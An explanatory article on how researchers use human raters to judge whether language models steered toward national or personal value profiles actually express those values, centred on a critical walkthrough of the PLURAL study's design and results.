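# Human preference evaluation of value-steered language model outputs

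## Value steering and why people are asked to judge it

Value steering changes a large language model's (LLM's) answers so that they express a chosen set of values. Developers can write instructions into the prompt, train the model further, or alter its activations, the internal numbers that the network computes as it generates text. They steer toward a target value profile, a record of which values a person, group or country ranks as more and less important. Human preference evaluation is one test of whether the steering worked. Researchers recruit raters from the relevant value group, meaning people who share the profile or at least the country, party or religion used as a proxy for it. The raters see two answers to the same prompt, usually one steered and one from an unsteered baseline, and choose which fits the values better.

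Interest in steering comes from dissatisfaction with standard training, which gives a model one way of behaving for all its users. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, argue that this fails for advice on careers or social conflicts, where there is often no single correct answer. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) steered models toward the values of particular countries and had people from three of them judge the answers. They start from evidence that LLMs lean toward Western values, and note that even models built for one region can write its language fluently and still reflect American values.

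For example, a user might write that her parents want her to take over the family bakery, but a design firm in another city has offered her a job and she cannot decide. One answer might be: "It's your life, and you know what work excites you. Take the design job, and tell your parents plainly why." Another might be: "Your parents built the bakery for the family. Talk to them first, and look for a way to keep it going." Both answers are clear, polite and about equally long, but the first is based on the user's independence and the second on the family's continuity. If the target value profile ranks tradition above independence, steering should make the second answer more likely.

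In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) define steering by both the value a response should express and how strongly it should express it. The developer supplies a prompt x and a set of pairs (aᵢ, λᵢ), each giving a value and its intended intensity. The model counts as steerable if the intensity of each value in its response y is close to the intensity requested, I(y | x, aᵢ) ≈ λᵢ. An answer insisting that a daughter must never leave the family business would express tradition too strongly for a profile that ranks it only slightly above independence.

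### Three ways to steer

Prompting puts the target in the model's instructions and leaves the model itself unchanged. The instructions can be a single sentence giving the user's country or a full list of values with definitions.

Preference fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the parameters learned in training. In the common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers pair each prompt with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, and train the model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. For value steering, the preferred answer is the one that expresses the target value.

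In activation steering, researchers run the model on texts that express a value and texts that do not, and compute a steering vector from the difference in activations. They then add this vector to the model's activations while it writes, leaving the instructions and weights unchanged.

Developers can also combine these methods. Poole and Jahanbakhsh paired a prompt with DPO and, separately, with activation steering. Each combination did better than either of its parts on their automatic measures of value fit.

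### Writing down the target value profile

To describe individuals' values, researchers often use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement are compatible because the same actions usually serve both. Universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people and of nature, is opposite power and usually conflicts with it. A later version of the theory divides the circle into 19 narrower values.

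The circle matters for steering because steering toward one value can shift others. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for 20 values and compared the similarities between the vectors with those the circle predicts. Methods that derive a vector from activation differences over many contrasting texts partly reproduced the predicted order, with a rank correlation of up to 0.51. Methods that optimise a vector directly for its effect on the output steered about as well but showed almost no such order. Where the vectors followed the circle, steering toward one value also raised compatible values and lowered opposing ones. A rater comparing a steered answer with an unsteered one may therefore be seeing several shifts at once.

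The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures a person's priorities indirectly. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and respondents rate on a six-point scale how much that person is like them. GESIS, a German social-science institute, documents the 21-item version that the European Social Survey has used since 2002. Analysts reverse the answers so that 6 means "very much like me", then average them for each value. Universalism has three items, and each of the other values has two. A revised questionnaire has 57 items, three for each of the 19 narrower values.

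Some people say that nearly every portrait resembles them, and others say so of very few. Analysts correct the averages for this by centring, which means subtracting a person's mean over all items from each of that person's value scores. Suppose Ana scores 5.0 on tradition and averages 5.2 across the questionnaire, while Ben scores 4.0 on tradition and averages 3.1. Ana's centred score is −0.2 and Ben's is +0.9, so tradition ranks higher among Ben's priorities even though Ana gave it the higher rating. The same arithmetic works for a population. In the 2012 survey, Germans averaged 5.20 on benevolence and 3.80 on conformity, which GESIS gives as +0.89 and −0.47 after centring. Centring is the convention, but *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* acknowledges that it has critics and repeats its analysis on uncentred scores.

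A centred profile can feed straight into the steering. For every question, Poole and Jahanbakhsh have an LLM give each value v a relevance score rᵥ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and multiply it by the user's centred score uᵥ:

sᵥ = uᵥ · rᵥ

The two values with the highest products become the target for that answer. Ben scores +0.9 on tradition. If he scored +1.2 on security and asked the question about the bakery, and the relevance scores were 1 for tradition and 0.5 for security, the products would be 0.9 and 0.6, so tradition would rank higher.

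Comparing countries by their PVQ means is riskier. GESIS tested the 21-item version across 29 countries and found that the items relate to their values in the same way everywhere, but baseline responses to particular items differ between countries. A gap between two national averages may therefore come from how people respond to the items rather than from a difference in values. GESIS recommends the revised questionnaire for such comparisons.

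Many country profiles come instead from the World Values Survey, an international programme that has run since the early 1980s. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced its results to two dimensions, which the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains. The scale from traditional to secular-rational values measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The scale from survival to self-expression values measures how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives, which is roughly the difference between the two answers to the baker's daughter. A country's profile is then a point on a map, which is compact but hides disagreement within the country. Researchers can instead keep the survey answers themselves as the target. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) does this by comparing four models'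 responses to 101 questions derived from the survey with the spread of answers in the corresponding country.

GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness) is a research programme that Robert House founded in 1991 to study culture and leadership. It describes a society on nine dimensions, shortened here from GLOBE's *An overview of the 2004 study*.

| Dimension | What a high score means |
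|---|---|
| Performance orientation | The society rewards improvement and excellence |
| Assertiveness | People are confrontational and aggressive with one another |
| Future orientation | People plan, invest and put off gratification |
| Humane orientation | The society rewards fairness, generosity and kindness |
| Institutional collectivism | Institutions reward collective action and shared resources |
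| In-group collectivism | People take pride in their family or organisation and are loyal to it |
| Gender egalitarianism | The society keeps gender inequality small |
| Power distance | The community accepts authority and status privileges |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People rely on norms, rules and procedures to make life predictable |

GLOBE's scores come from more than 17,000 middle managers in 62 cultures, so they record how managers see their society and may miss how others see it. Each dimension has two scores per country, an "as is" score for present practice and a "should be" score for what respondents aspire to, and anyone steering a model toward GLOBE has to choose between them. GLOBE counts power distance among the dimensions that people everywhere find undesirable, so a model steered to a country's "as is" score could express a deference to authority that its people recognise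 but don't want.

### What an LLM judge leaves open

The cheapest way to test steered answers against a numerical value profile is to have a second language model, the LLM judge, score them on the same dimensions. Researchers give the judge an answer, definitions of the values and a scale, and it returns a score. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had GPT-4o-mini score each answer from 1 to 6 on all 19 Schwartz values, then correlated the scores with the user's profile over the values relevant to the question. The average rank correlation was 0.13 for the unsteered model and 0.52 for DPO combined with prompting. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5 Mini score answers from 1 to 7 on the GLOBE dimensions and measured how far the average scores were from the target country's scores.

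Results like these show that the text moved toward the profile according to the judge's scores, but they don't show whether members of the group would recognise their values in it. The judge learned what tradition sounds like from its training data, and the steered model may have learned from much the same data. If both have absorbed the same stereotype of a country, a caricature of that country will score well. Telling the judge to take a national point of view does not obviously help. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) instructs the judge to act as an expert from the country concerned, and *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gives it the country's name and four five-point scales, but both scores still depend on a model's picture of the country.

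LLM judges also disagree with each other. Kim and colleagues had several LLMs rate how far the same texts supported or opposed a value, on a scale from −10 to 10. The rate of sign flips, where one model scored a text as support and another scored it as opposition, was 48 percent. It fell to 29 percent when the models ranked the texts against each other instead.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh nevertheless prefer an LLM judge to user ratings. They argue that when people rate whether an answer reflects their values, they also respond to other qualities that steering changes. They add that even trained annotators agree only moderately about which values a text expresses, and that LLM labels can match the annotators' consensus better than a single annotator does. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two readers each picked a text's main value from Schwartz's ten, and they chose the same one for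 62.4 percent of 1,000 texts. But saying which of two answers sounds more like the values of one's own country is a different task, and it needs no training in Schwartz's categories. The first objection is stronger, because raters may choose a steered answer for being warmer or better argued, so a human study has to keep such differences small.

### What a human study has to fix

Studies usually use pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads two responses and picks one. Raters don't have to decide whether an answer deserves a 4 or a 5, which avoids the differences in scale use that centring corrects in questionnaires. The summary figure is the preference share, the proportion of judgments in which the rater picked the steered response. A share of 50 percent means no preference either way.

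A preference share of, say, 65 percent means little unless readers know who judged the outputs, what the judges were asked, and what the steered outputs were compared with.

The raters might be a cross-section of a country, people who rated tradition among their top values on a questionnaire, or whoever was available on a recruitment website. They might be asked the question that Agarwal and colleagues used, "Which response is more typical of values commonly held in [Country]?", or asked which answer fits their own values, or asked to match the two answers against a written profile. The same person can choose different answers depending on the task. Beating the unsteered model shows only that steering moved the answers in a direction that raters recognise. A developer deciding whether fine-tuning is worthwhile needs a stronger baseline, such as the same model with the country's name in its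 prompt.

This closely resembles the work raters already do for AI companies, which train models on people's choices between pairs of answers. In that work, the goal is to learn what raters like. If they prefer an answer because it is shorter or friendlier, that is useful information, and training should make the model's answers shorter or friendlier. In a test of value steering, the same choice is an error, because it counts as evidence about values when it was about style. Agarwal and colleagues make the related complaint that existing preference datasets with international raters mostly record which generic assistant answers people like, without isolating the values behind the choice.

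Liking and recognition can also conflict. A rater may judge the bakery answer more typical of her country and still want the other one for herself. A training dataset should record which answer she wants, while a study that asks about the country needs her judgment of what is typical there. Liking and recognition are harder to separate when the question is about a rater's own values, because people tend to like answers that share their values. A study that asks such questions needs stronger evidence that its raters were not simply choosing the answer they liked more.

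## A complete study: country-steered models judged in India, Brazil and Japan

PLURAL is a dataset of about 500,000 synthetic training examples that Agarwal and colleagues generated from a survey of human values. To test whether the dataset could steer a model toward a country's values, they trained separate versions of one model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They scored all five automatically, then recruited 176 people from India, Brazil and Japan to compare the tuned models' answers with those of the untuned model or a model trained on a different preference dataset. Raters picked the tuned model's answer about two thirds of the time over the untuned model's and 57 percent of the time over the other model's. The 57 percent result was not significantly above half.

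### From survey answers to tuned models

The study uses the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with the European Values Study and contains answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues sorted related questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or what is worth pursuing, such as whether children should be obedient. They dropped questions about how the world is (whether elections are fair) and about personal practice (how often someone attends religious services), because the answers don't specify what a model should recommend in a dilemma. The distinction is not always clear, and two of the researchers who classified the groups independently agreed on 79.7 percent of them.

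They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. For each respondent and question group, they gave an LLM the person's demographic details, the questions and the person's answers. The LLM wrote five dilemmas that such a person might bring to an assistant, each with a preferred answer that followed the survey responses and a dispreferred answer that argued the other way. A second prompt expanded both answers to the length of an ordinary chatbot reply. With 41 groups and five dilemmas per group, 100 respondents yield up to 20,500 pairs per country. After filtering and setting some pairs aside for validation, the authors had between 17,400 and 18,884 training pairs for each of the five countries.

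One of these pairs comes from the survey answers of a Brazilian woman in her fifties. In the dilemma, her coworkers are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents at their factory, and she fears losing her job. The preferred answer tells her to stay out of the strike and report the hazards through official channels. The dispreferred answer tells her that the factory's safety is worth fighting for. Both answers take the danger seriously and argue at length, so they differ mainly in whether they put job security or collective action first.

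The conversion kept much of what distinguishes the countries. A simple classifier identified which of the five countries a respondent came from 89.4 percent of the time using the survey answers and 78.0 percent of the time using the generated pairs, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The authors also read 50 pairs and judged 98 percent of them faithful to the survey, although they noticed a few details that didn't belong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan.

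Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on only the target country's pairs. Each run went through the data once and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stayed fixed. All the pairs are in English, to avoid mixing differences in language with differences in values. They describe this as a simple test of whether a model can learn anything about a country's values from the data, and don't claim that a separate model for each country is the best way to use the data.

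### The automated test that supplied the prompts

Raters saw prompts from an existing benchmark, *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which has 900 open-ended prompts, 100 for each of the nine GLOBE dimensions. Karinshak, Hu and colleagues wrote ten prompts per dimension and had GPT-4 write the rest. Each prompt describes a situation and asks for a decision, such as whether to pay bonuses by merit or give everyone in the same role the same amount.

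Agarwal and colleagues chose GLOBE because it rests on different respondents and a different theory from the survey behind the training data. A model that had only learned to echo that survey's questions would have no obvious advantage. For each dimension d, they averaged the LLM judge's scores over the 100 answers to get μ̂_d, and compared this with the country's own GLOBE score, μ*_d. The model's error is the average gap over the nine dimensions:

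MAE = (1/9) Σ_d |μ̂_d − μ*_d|

For India, tuning reduced the model's error from 1.304 to 0.943 points on the seven-point scale, a fall of 27.7 percent. This was the largest improvement among the five countries, and Japan's, at 15.7 percent, was the smallest. On average over the five countries, the tuned models came closer to the target on seven of the nine dimensions, barely changed on gender egalitarianism and got worse on humane orientation.

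These figures depend on the judge, GPT-5 Mini. Its scores agreed closely with those of two stronger models on 500 responses, but Agarwal and colleagues did not check them against human ratings, on the grounds that Karinshak and colleagues had already validated the judge prompt. But that validation tested a weighted combination of four older models, with the weights fitted to human ratings of 144 responses. The combined score predicted human ratings of 72 further responses well (R² = 0.88), but this result does not necessarily apply to one different model used without the weights. The preference study was therefore the only part of the evaluation in which people judged what the tuned models wrote.

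### The raters and the two baselines

Agarwal and colleagues recruited the raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and paid them $8 an hour. Everyone passed an attention check at the end of the survey. Raters from all three countries compared the tuned model with the untuned one, and separate groups from India and Brazil compared it with the second baseline.

| | India | Brazil | Japan |
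|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, tuned against untuned model | 31 | 40 | 33 |
| Raters, tuned model against second baseline | 37 | 35 | none |
| Men | 53 of 68 | 57 of 75 | 20 of 33 |
| Under 30 | 52 of 68 | 41 of 75 | 3 of 33 |
| Aged 60 or over | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The paper acknowledges that its raters skew young and male, mainly in India and Brazil, where more than three quarters were men and about nine in ten were under 40. The Japanese raters were older and more evenly spread. The India results therefore largely reflect what young Indian men think is typical of India.

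The study dropped Malaysia and Zimbabwe because Prolific had too few participants there. It is unclear where the Indian raters lived, because Agarwal and colleagues don't say whether "from India" means residence or nationality. Prolific's help pages include Brazil and Japan, but not India, among the countries where its members may live. However, its undated *Product Updates* page mentions more than 1,000 new participants from eight countries, including India. Someone who left India years ago may have a different picture of what Indians commonly value.

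The second baseline was the same Llama model trained on Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset of people's choices between model responses that Zhang, Milli and colleagues introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). The dataset covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, so no Japanese group could judge this comparison. Agarwal and colleagues kept only conversations that annotators from the target country had started themselves, because those annotators had been told to raise something important to them or representative of their values. This left 53,988 training rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, both well above PLURAL's roughly 18,000, so a larger training set could not explain any advantage the PLURAL model showed.

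The researchers also considered using PRISM, a preference dataset with participants from 75 countries, as a baseline but rejected it. It includes nine people from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil, too few to train a model for any of the three countries.

### What each rater saw

For each comparison, Agarwal and colleagues generated answers from both models and selected the 36 prompts on which the automated scores differed most, so that the difference in values would be visible. They argue that this selection favours neither model because a GLOBE score records a position on a dimension and no position is the right answer. The preference shares come from prompts on which the models clearly diverged, and may not hold for ordinary ones.

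Each rater judged ten prompts, drawn at random from the 36, with the two answers in random order. Both models had instructions to stay under 100 words, to minimize the influence of length and presentation on the choice. The design gives 1,040 judgments for the comparison with the untuned model and 720 for the comparison with the Community Alignment model. The 31 Indian raters in the first comparison supplied about nine judgments per prompt.

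In one scenario shown to Japanese raters, a senior job opens at your company. You have the right skills, but applying would put you in direct competition with several coworkers. You must decide whether to apply assertively or hold back to protect your relationships with them. Response A (93 words) is to apply, for reasons of self-worth, confidence and growth within the company. Response B (82 words) is to decline, because competing could create tension and damage relationships that collaboration depends on. Agarwal and colleagues don't identify which model wrote which response.

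The two answers suit the study because they take clearly different sides but are similar in length and tone. They are also quite unlike the training pairs, in which a user asks for advice, because here the model speaks as the employee and says what it would do. If tuning had only taught the model to give Japanese-sounding advice to users, it might not have changed these answers. A preference for the tuned model on such prompts is therefore some evidence that the training carried over to a new format.

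For each pair, raters first chose the response more typical of values commonly held in their country. The question came with a note to think about the country overall, since its values "may or may not match your own views". Raters then chose the response that better aligned with their own values, and could explain their choices if they wished.

### Why the authors reported only the country question

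Agarwal and colleagues wanted to learn about countries but could not recruit representative samples at this scale. If they had relied on raters' own values, the Indian result would have reflected the priorities of men in their twenties. They asked raters about their country instead, which lets a rater report on people unlike himself. The authors say this reduces the sampling bias but does not remove it, because a young man's impression of his country may also differ from an older woman's.

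The study cites Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), *On "Nationology"*, for the idea that a country has values to report on. That paper answers critics who say that nations vary too much internally to be useful units of culture. It argues that culture is collective by definition, and that averaging over many individuals removes random variation and leaves a national tendency. This argument supports using a national average as the target, but it does not show that an individual rater can perceive that average.

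Preferences also vary widely around such averages. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, to choose between responses that took opposite positions on the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map. Preferences clustered around the balanced middle, but in each country a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the map's four quadrants. An Indian rater who calls an answer typical is placing it near the middle of Indian opinion, and many Indians would still disagree with it.

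Agarwal and colleagues asked raters about their own values but did not report the answers. They had included the question partly to help raters separate their own views from their country's, and they considered the sample too small to estimate a population's values from personal ones. The small sample is a good reason not to present the answers as national results. But if the answers showed that raters often called the tuned answer typical while preferring the other for themselves, they would rule out personal preference as the explanation for the result.

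At least one rater made the distinction, writing that Japanese society emphasises harmony and unity, and that "I personally place more importance on individual expression and human diversity". Without the counts, readers cannot tell how often raters did this.

### The results

The results are estimated probabilities that a rater chose the PLURAL-tuned model. They come from a mixed-effects logistic regression, which accounts for repeated judgments by the same rater and on the same prompt.

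| Baseline | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.72 | 0.58 (not significant) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment model | 0.62 | 0.52 (not significant) | not tested | 0.57 (not significant) |

Against the untuned model, the results are clear for India and Japan, with p-values below 0.001. The result for Brazil is not clear, even though it had the most raters in that comparison, and 40 people may still be too few to establish a modest preference. Against the Community Alignment model, only the Indian raters showed a significant preference. According to the abstract of PLURAL, evaluators in all three countries judged its responses more representative of their national values, but neither comparison establishes this for Brazil.

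Brazil may have been a harder target. Agarwal and colleagues note, in explaining a separate experiment, that Brazil's GLOBE profile is further from the global average than India's. A model can get closer to India partly by moving toward that average, without learning much that is specific to India, but the same shift would help less in Brazil. The preference shares don't show whether this happened, because no rater compared the Indian model's answers with the Japanese model's. The tuned models did resemble one another closely on the automated scores.

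The human and automated results also rank the countries differently. Automated error fell least in Japan, by 15.7 percent compared with 27.7 percent in India, yet Japanese raters chose the tuned model almost as often as Indian raters did. Brazil's improvement was between the two, but its raters chose the tuned model least often. The results for the second baseline, a model trained on Community Alignment, show a similar mismatch. By the automated score, that training helped moderately in India and not at all in Brazil, so the PLURAL model should have beaten this baseline more easily in Brazil, but Brazilian raters split almost evenly between the two.

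This doesn't prove the judge wrong. The study covers only three countries, the preference shares are uncertain, and the automated error averages over all 900 prompts, while raters saw only the 36 with the largest gaps. Automated error also measures distance from a target, and India's tuned model was still almost a full point away on the average dimension. A preference share records only which of two answers raters thought came closer, and both could have been far off. But knowing only that error had fallen by 20 percent in a country would not have been enough to predict how its raters would vote.

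Raters' optional comments give some idea of what they noticed. One Japanese rater saw the virtue of *ganbari*, doing one's best, in a tuned answer, and Brazilian comments mentioned collective benefit and equity. An Indian rater compared two plans for a family reunion. The baseline suggested fixing a recurring date, and the tuned model suggested a WhatsApp group to keep everyone in touch, which the rater called "quintessentially Indian". Agarwal and colleagues count this as cultural alignment, and the rater did connect the app to extended family life. But it is weaker evidence about values, because both plans serve family closeness and the tuned answer differed by including a familiar local habit.

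### The missing comparison with prompting

Agarwal and colleagues also tested two simpler ways of steering, both through the prompt, and evaluated them only with the automated score. In the first, they told the untuned model that the user was from the target country. This reduced the error by 1.4 to 6.3 percent, but none of the reductions was significant. In the second, they put the country's nine GLOBE scores into the prompt, which gave the model the same numbers that the test would compare it with. The results were inconsistent and often no better than the untuned model's. Both prompts also told the model not to mention the country explicitly.

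The paper gives no reason for leaving these baselines out of the human study. Their weak automated results may have made them seem not worth the cost of more raters. But a developer deciding whether to fine-tune still needs the comparison. A rater might well have recognised her country in a prompted answer that the judge scored as barely different from the original.

The same limit applies to the claim that the data works because it comes from real survey answers. The test of this claim used a second training set for India, generated by the same steps but from PersonaHub, a collection of invented character descriptions. With about 5,000 pairs from each source, training on the PersonaHub data reduced the automated error by 7.0 percent, and training on the survey-based data reduced it by 18.1 percent. The gap is large and the comparison well controlled, but no Indian rater saw answers from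 the models trained on either set.

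## Choosing the question that raters answer

Agarwal and colleagues asked raters which response was more typical of their country and which one fit their own values. Researchers can also ask raters which response they prefer or which one fits a written value profile, or have them score how strongly a response expresses a particular value.

The pair about the senior job, from the Japanese part of that study, shows how one person's answers can vary by question. Response A is to apply and compete with coworkers, and response B is to hold back to protect good relations. Imagine a rater from Osaka named Keiko who answers all five questions.

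| Question | Keiko's answer | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which response do you prefer? | B | A repeats itself and reads like a job advertisement |
| Which response better fits your own values? | A | She would apply for the job herself |
| Which response is more typical of values commonly held in Japan? | B | She thinks most people in Japan would put the group first |
| Which response better fits this profile? (achievement high, conformity low) | A | Only A pursues success |
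| How strongly does each response express conformity, from 1 to 6? | A: 2, B: 5 | B holds back to avoid upsetting colleagues |

If B is the steered response, Keiko's answers to the preference and country questions count in favour of the steering, and her answer to the own-values question counts against it. She prefers B for reasons unrelated to values, but a study with only the preference question would record the same vote as if values were her reason.

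### Liking an answer and recognising one's values in it

Asking raters which output they prefer is the easiest question for them to answer, because they only have to judge what they like. It suits a developer who wants to know whether users will accept a steered model, but the answers are weak evidence about values because style also affects what people like.

The own-values question focuses the rater on one feature of the responses. Nobody can judge better than Keiko whether a response fits her values, but she can judge this only for herself. She may also choose a response because she wants other people to see her agree with it.

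Poole and Jahanbakhsh's data give some support to their objection that raters asked this question also respond to other qualities that steering changes. They had 52 people rate the logic of answers on a five-point scale, and the average was 4.10 for the unsteered model and 3.88 for the model steered with DPO and prompting. If raters in an own-values study marked steered answers down for weaker reasoning, the study would understate how well the steering had worked. If steering made answers warmer or more detailed, the study could overstate it.

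Trying to solve this by asking for a separate rating of quality and adjusting for it would remove some of the effect that the study is trying to measure, because values also affect how good an answer seems. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect people to find an answer more persuasive when it follows their priorities, so a rater may call an answer well argued partly because she agrees with it.

The reply to the objection is that people who use a steered model need to recognise their own values in its answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh instead want the values expressed in an answer to correspond to the user's questionnaire profile, and they say explicitly that they aren't trying to maximise agreement with users' decisions. For that purpose, a judge who applies Schwartz's definitions consistently may be more useful than the user. But if an answer scores well on those definitions and the user recognises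 none of her own values in it, the steering has not helped her much. The objection is a good argument for matching pairs closely in style, but only the user can report whether she recognises her values in an answer.

### Comparing the text with a definition

In a profile-match question, raters read a value profile and choose the response that fits it better. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) had annotators do this with Schwartz profiles. Raters' choices show whether a reader can detect the intended values in the text. Raters don't have to hold those values or come from a particular country, so they are much easier to recruit.

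Raters have to understand the profile. Conformity, in Schwartz's theory, means holding back from actions that might upset others or break social rules. Someone who takes the word to mean following fashion could match a response to the wrong profile. Raters may also take shortcuts, such as looking only at the first of ten values or choosing the response that repeats the profile's own words. A steered model could then do well by using the word "tradition" in every answer without giving different advice. If the written profile of a country is a caricature, the response that matches it best will also be a caricature.

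In a value-expression rating, raters score how strongly one response expresses one value. Unlike a choice between two responses, this rating can distinguish a mild expression of tradition from an overbearing one. Raters again need the definition, and they have to set aside whether they approve of the value. Keiko has to give B a high score for conformity even though she thinks B is bad advice.

A single rating is hard to interpret. On the six-point scale that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used, raters gave an average rating above 3 even to values that a classifier had marked as irrelevant to the scenario. A score of 4 for tradition is therefore weak evidence that a response is traditional. Researchers also need ratings of the baseline's response to the same prompt, and ratings for some values that the steering should not have changed.

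### How well people know their compatriots' values

The country-typicality question measures what raters believe about their country. Their answers are evidence about the country's actual values only if those beliefs are accurate, and research on similar beliefs suggests they may not be.

The best-known test, *National character does not reflect mean personality trait levels in 49 cultures* (Terracciano et al., 2005), compared ratings of national character from 3,989 people with the average personality of people in each culture, measured through self-reports and observer ratings. The national character ratings were reliable, so they were more than random guesses, but they did not match the measured averages.

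If Japanese raters choose the steered response 71 percent of the time, with a very small p-value, they agree with one another more than chance would explain. They could still be wrong about Japan, because a shared but mistaken picture of the country would produce the same numbers.

Living in a place does not guarantee an accurate picture of its people. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* describes a stereotype that southern Italians are warm and easy-going and northerners are colder and more organised. Foreigners and Italians from both regions believe it, but direct ratings of people's personalities show no difference between the regions. Similarly, Canadians describe the typical Canadian as almost the opposite of how Americans describe the typical American, but when people in both countries rated a compatriot they knew well, the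 average profiles were the same.

People may know more about their compatriots' values than about their personality traits, and the researchers' explanation for the 2005 result supports this possibility. Mongabay's *Simplified stereotypes of typical Americans, Brazilians, Chinese are common but mistaken* (2005) reports their suggestion that national stereotypes are social constructions, probably based on a culture's history, economic conditions, customs, myths and values. A belief that Japanese people are reserved could then be wrong about their temperament and still reflect the importance they place on restraint. The study gives reason for caution about typicality judgments, but it doesn't test them directly.

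Research on social norms comes closer, because it compares people's opinions with what others think those opinions are. In *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) surveyed nationally representative samples in 60 countries that together contain more than 80 percent of the world's population. They measured people's support for allowing women to work outside the home, which they call basic rights, and for giving women priority in hiring for leadership positions. They also measured how much support people thought each had in their society.

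People all over the world misjudged support for the two policies. In less gender-equal countries, they underestimated support for both, especially among men. In more gender-equal countries, they underestimated support for basic rights but overestimated support for priority in hiring, especially among women. Gender egalitarianism is one of the nine GLOBE dimensions, so a typicality study that uses GLOBE prompts may ask raters about the kind of opinion that people misjudge.

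In a 2024 version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues identify three sources of error. People assume that others share their views (false consensus), overestimate how common minority views are, and assume that men and women hold the opinions stereotypical of their gender. The researchers attribute the global pattern mainly to the last two.

These errors have different consequences for a typicality study. Overweighting the minority pulls estimates toward 50 percent. If 90 percent of a country supports a policy, people might guess 75 percent, but most of them would still choose the correct response as more typical. A false belief about what men think could move the estimate past 50 percent and reverse the choice. False consensus lets raters' own values influence an answer that is supposed to be about the country. If the raters are young Indian men, their judgments about India could partly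 reflect the opinions of young Indian men.

In line with this concern, *Misperception of peer beliefs reinforces inequitable gender norms among Tanzanian men* reports that men in an urbanising area overestimated their peers' support for inequitable gender norms, and that those who overestimated most were themselves the least supportive of women's empowerment. The paper interprets this as evidence that mistaken beliefs about peers influence men's own attitudes, although the same correlation could arise if men assume their peers share their attitudes. It also concludes that researchers, like participants, make mistakes when estimating a community's norms.

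The errors are not always large. In *Regional variation in social norm nudges*, 7,191 people rated their support for a set of EU climate goals on a five-point scale and estimated the support of others. Actual support averaged 3.83 and estimated support averaged 3.68. The averages hide a bigger difference in strength of opinion:

| | Own view | Estimate of others' view |
|---|---|---|
| Completely support | 28% | 9% |
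| Support | 42% | 61% |
| Total | 70% | 70% |

The totals are identical, so respondents were right about how many people were on each side but wrong about how strongly those people felt. Raters with this kind of knowledge could do well when one response favours the goals and the other opposes them, but they would be less trustworthy when one endorses the goals mildly and the other strongly. Pairs in steering studies often differ in strength, because the steered model may give the same advice as the other model but more forcefully.

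### Why ask about the country anyway

The alternative, asking a small convenience sample about their own values, cannot reliably estimate the kind of national tendency that Akaliyski and colleagues describe.

A simple model shows the trade-off. Let μ be a country's true average position on some value. If n raters report their own positions, their average will tend toward μ + s, where s is the difference in average position between the kind of people sampled and the whole country. If they report what they think the country's position is, their average will tend toward μ + b, where b is the error they share about their country. A larger n reduces the random variation in both averages but doesn't change s or b.

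Asking raters what people in their country would prefer is better than asking what they prefer themselves when their average error about the country's preferences is smaller in size than the gap between their own average preferences and the country's. That gap could easily be large for the Indian raters that Agarwal and colleagues recruited, so the country question is a reasonable choice there. But people tend to assume that others share their views (false consensus), so part of the gap carries over into the raters' error about their country.

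Researchers can get some idea of b by showing raters a few questions from the World Values Survey, asking them to estimate how people in their country answered, and comparing the estimates with the published results. If raters are badly wrong about attitudes to obedience in children, their typicality judgments on prompts about obedience deserve little weight. The check works best with survey questions on the same values as the prompts, because raters who know their country's attitudes to religion may not know its attitudes to gender.

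A more radical defence comes from cultural psychologists who take an intersubjective approach. They hold that shared beliefs about what others value are part of a culture, accurate or not, because people act on them. Keiko might stay out of the competition because she expects her colleagues to disapprove, even if most of them would privately admire her for applying. Consistent with this, Bursztyn and colleagues found that both actual and perceived support for the two policies were associated with women's employment and with actions promoting women's representation in leadership.

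On the intersubjective view, typicality judgments are direct evidence about perceived culture, which may be what an application needs. For example, a model that helps a newcomer to Japan anticipate colleagues' reactions should be accurate about what people there think is normal. But the intersubjective view doesn't justify relying on typicality judgments for a model meant to represent the Japanese public, because that model should reflect what people actually value.

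### How a stereotyped answer can win

A choice between two responses makes the problem of shared error worse, because raters have no way to say that a response goes too far. Suppose a country averages 4.5 on a seven-point scale from individual to group priorities. The unsteered response scores 3.8, which is 0.7 points below the average, and the steered response scores 6.8, which is 2.3 points above it. Raters think of their country as group-minded, so they choose the steered response because it is the only one clearly on the side of the group. The steered response therefore counts as a success in the study, even though it is further from the country's average.

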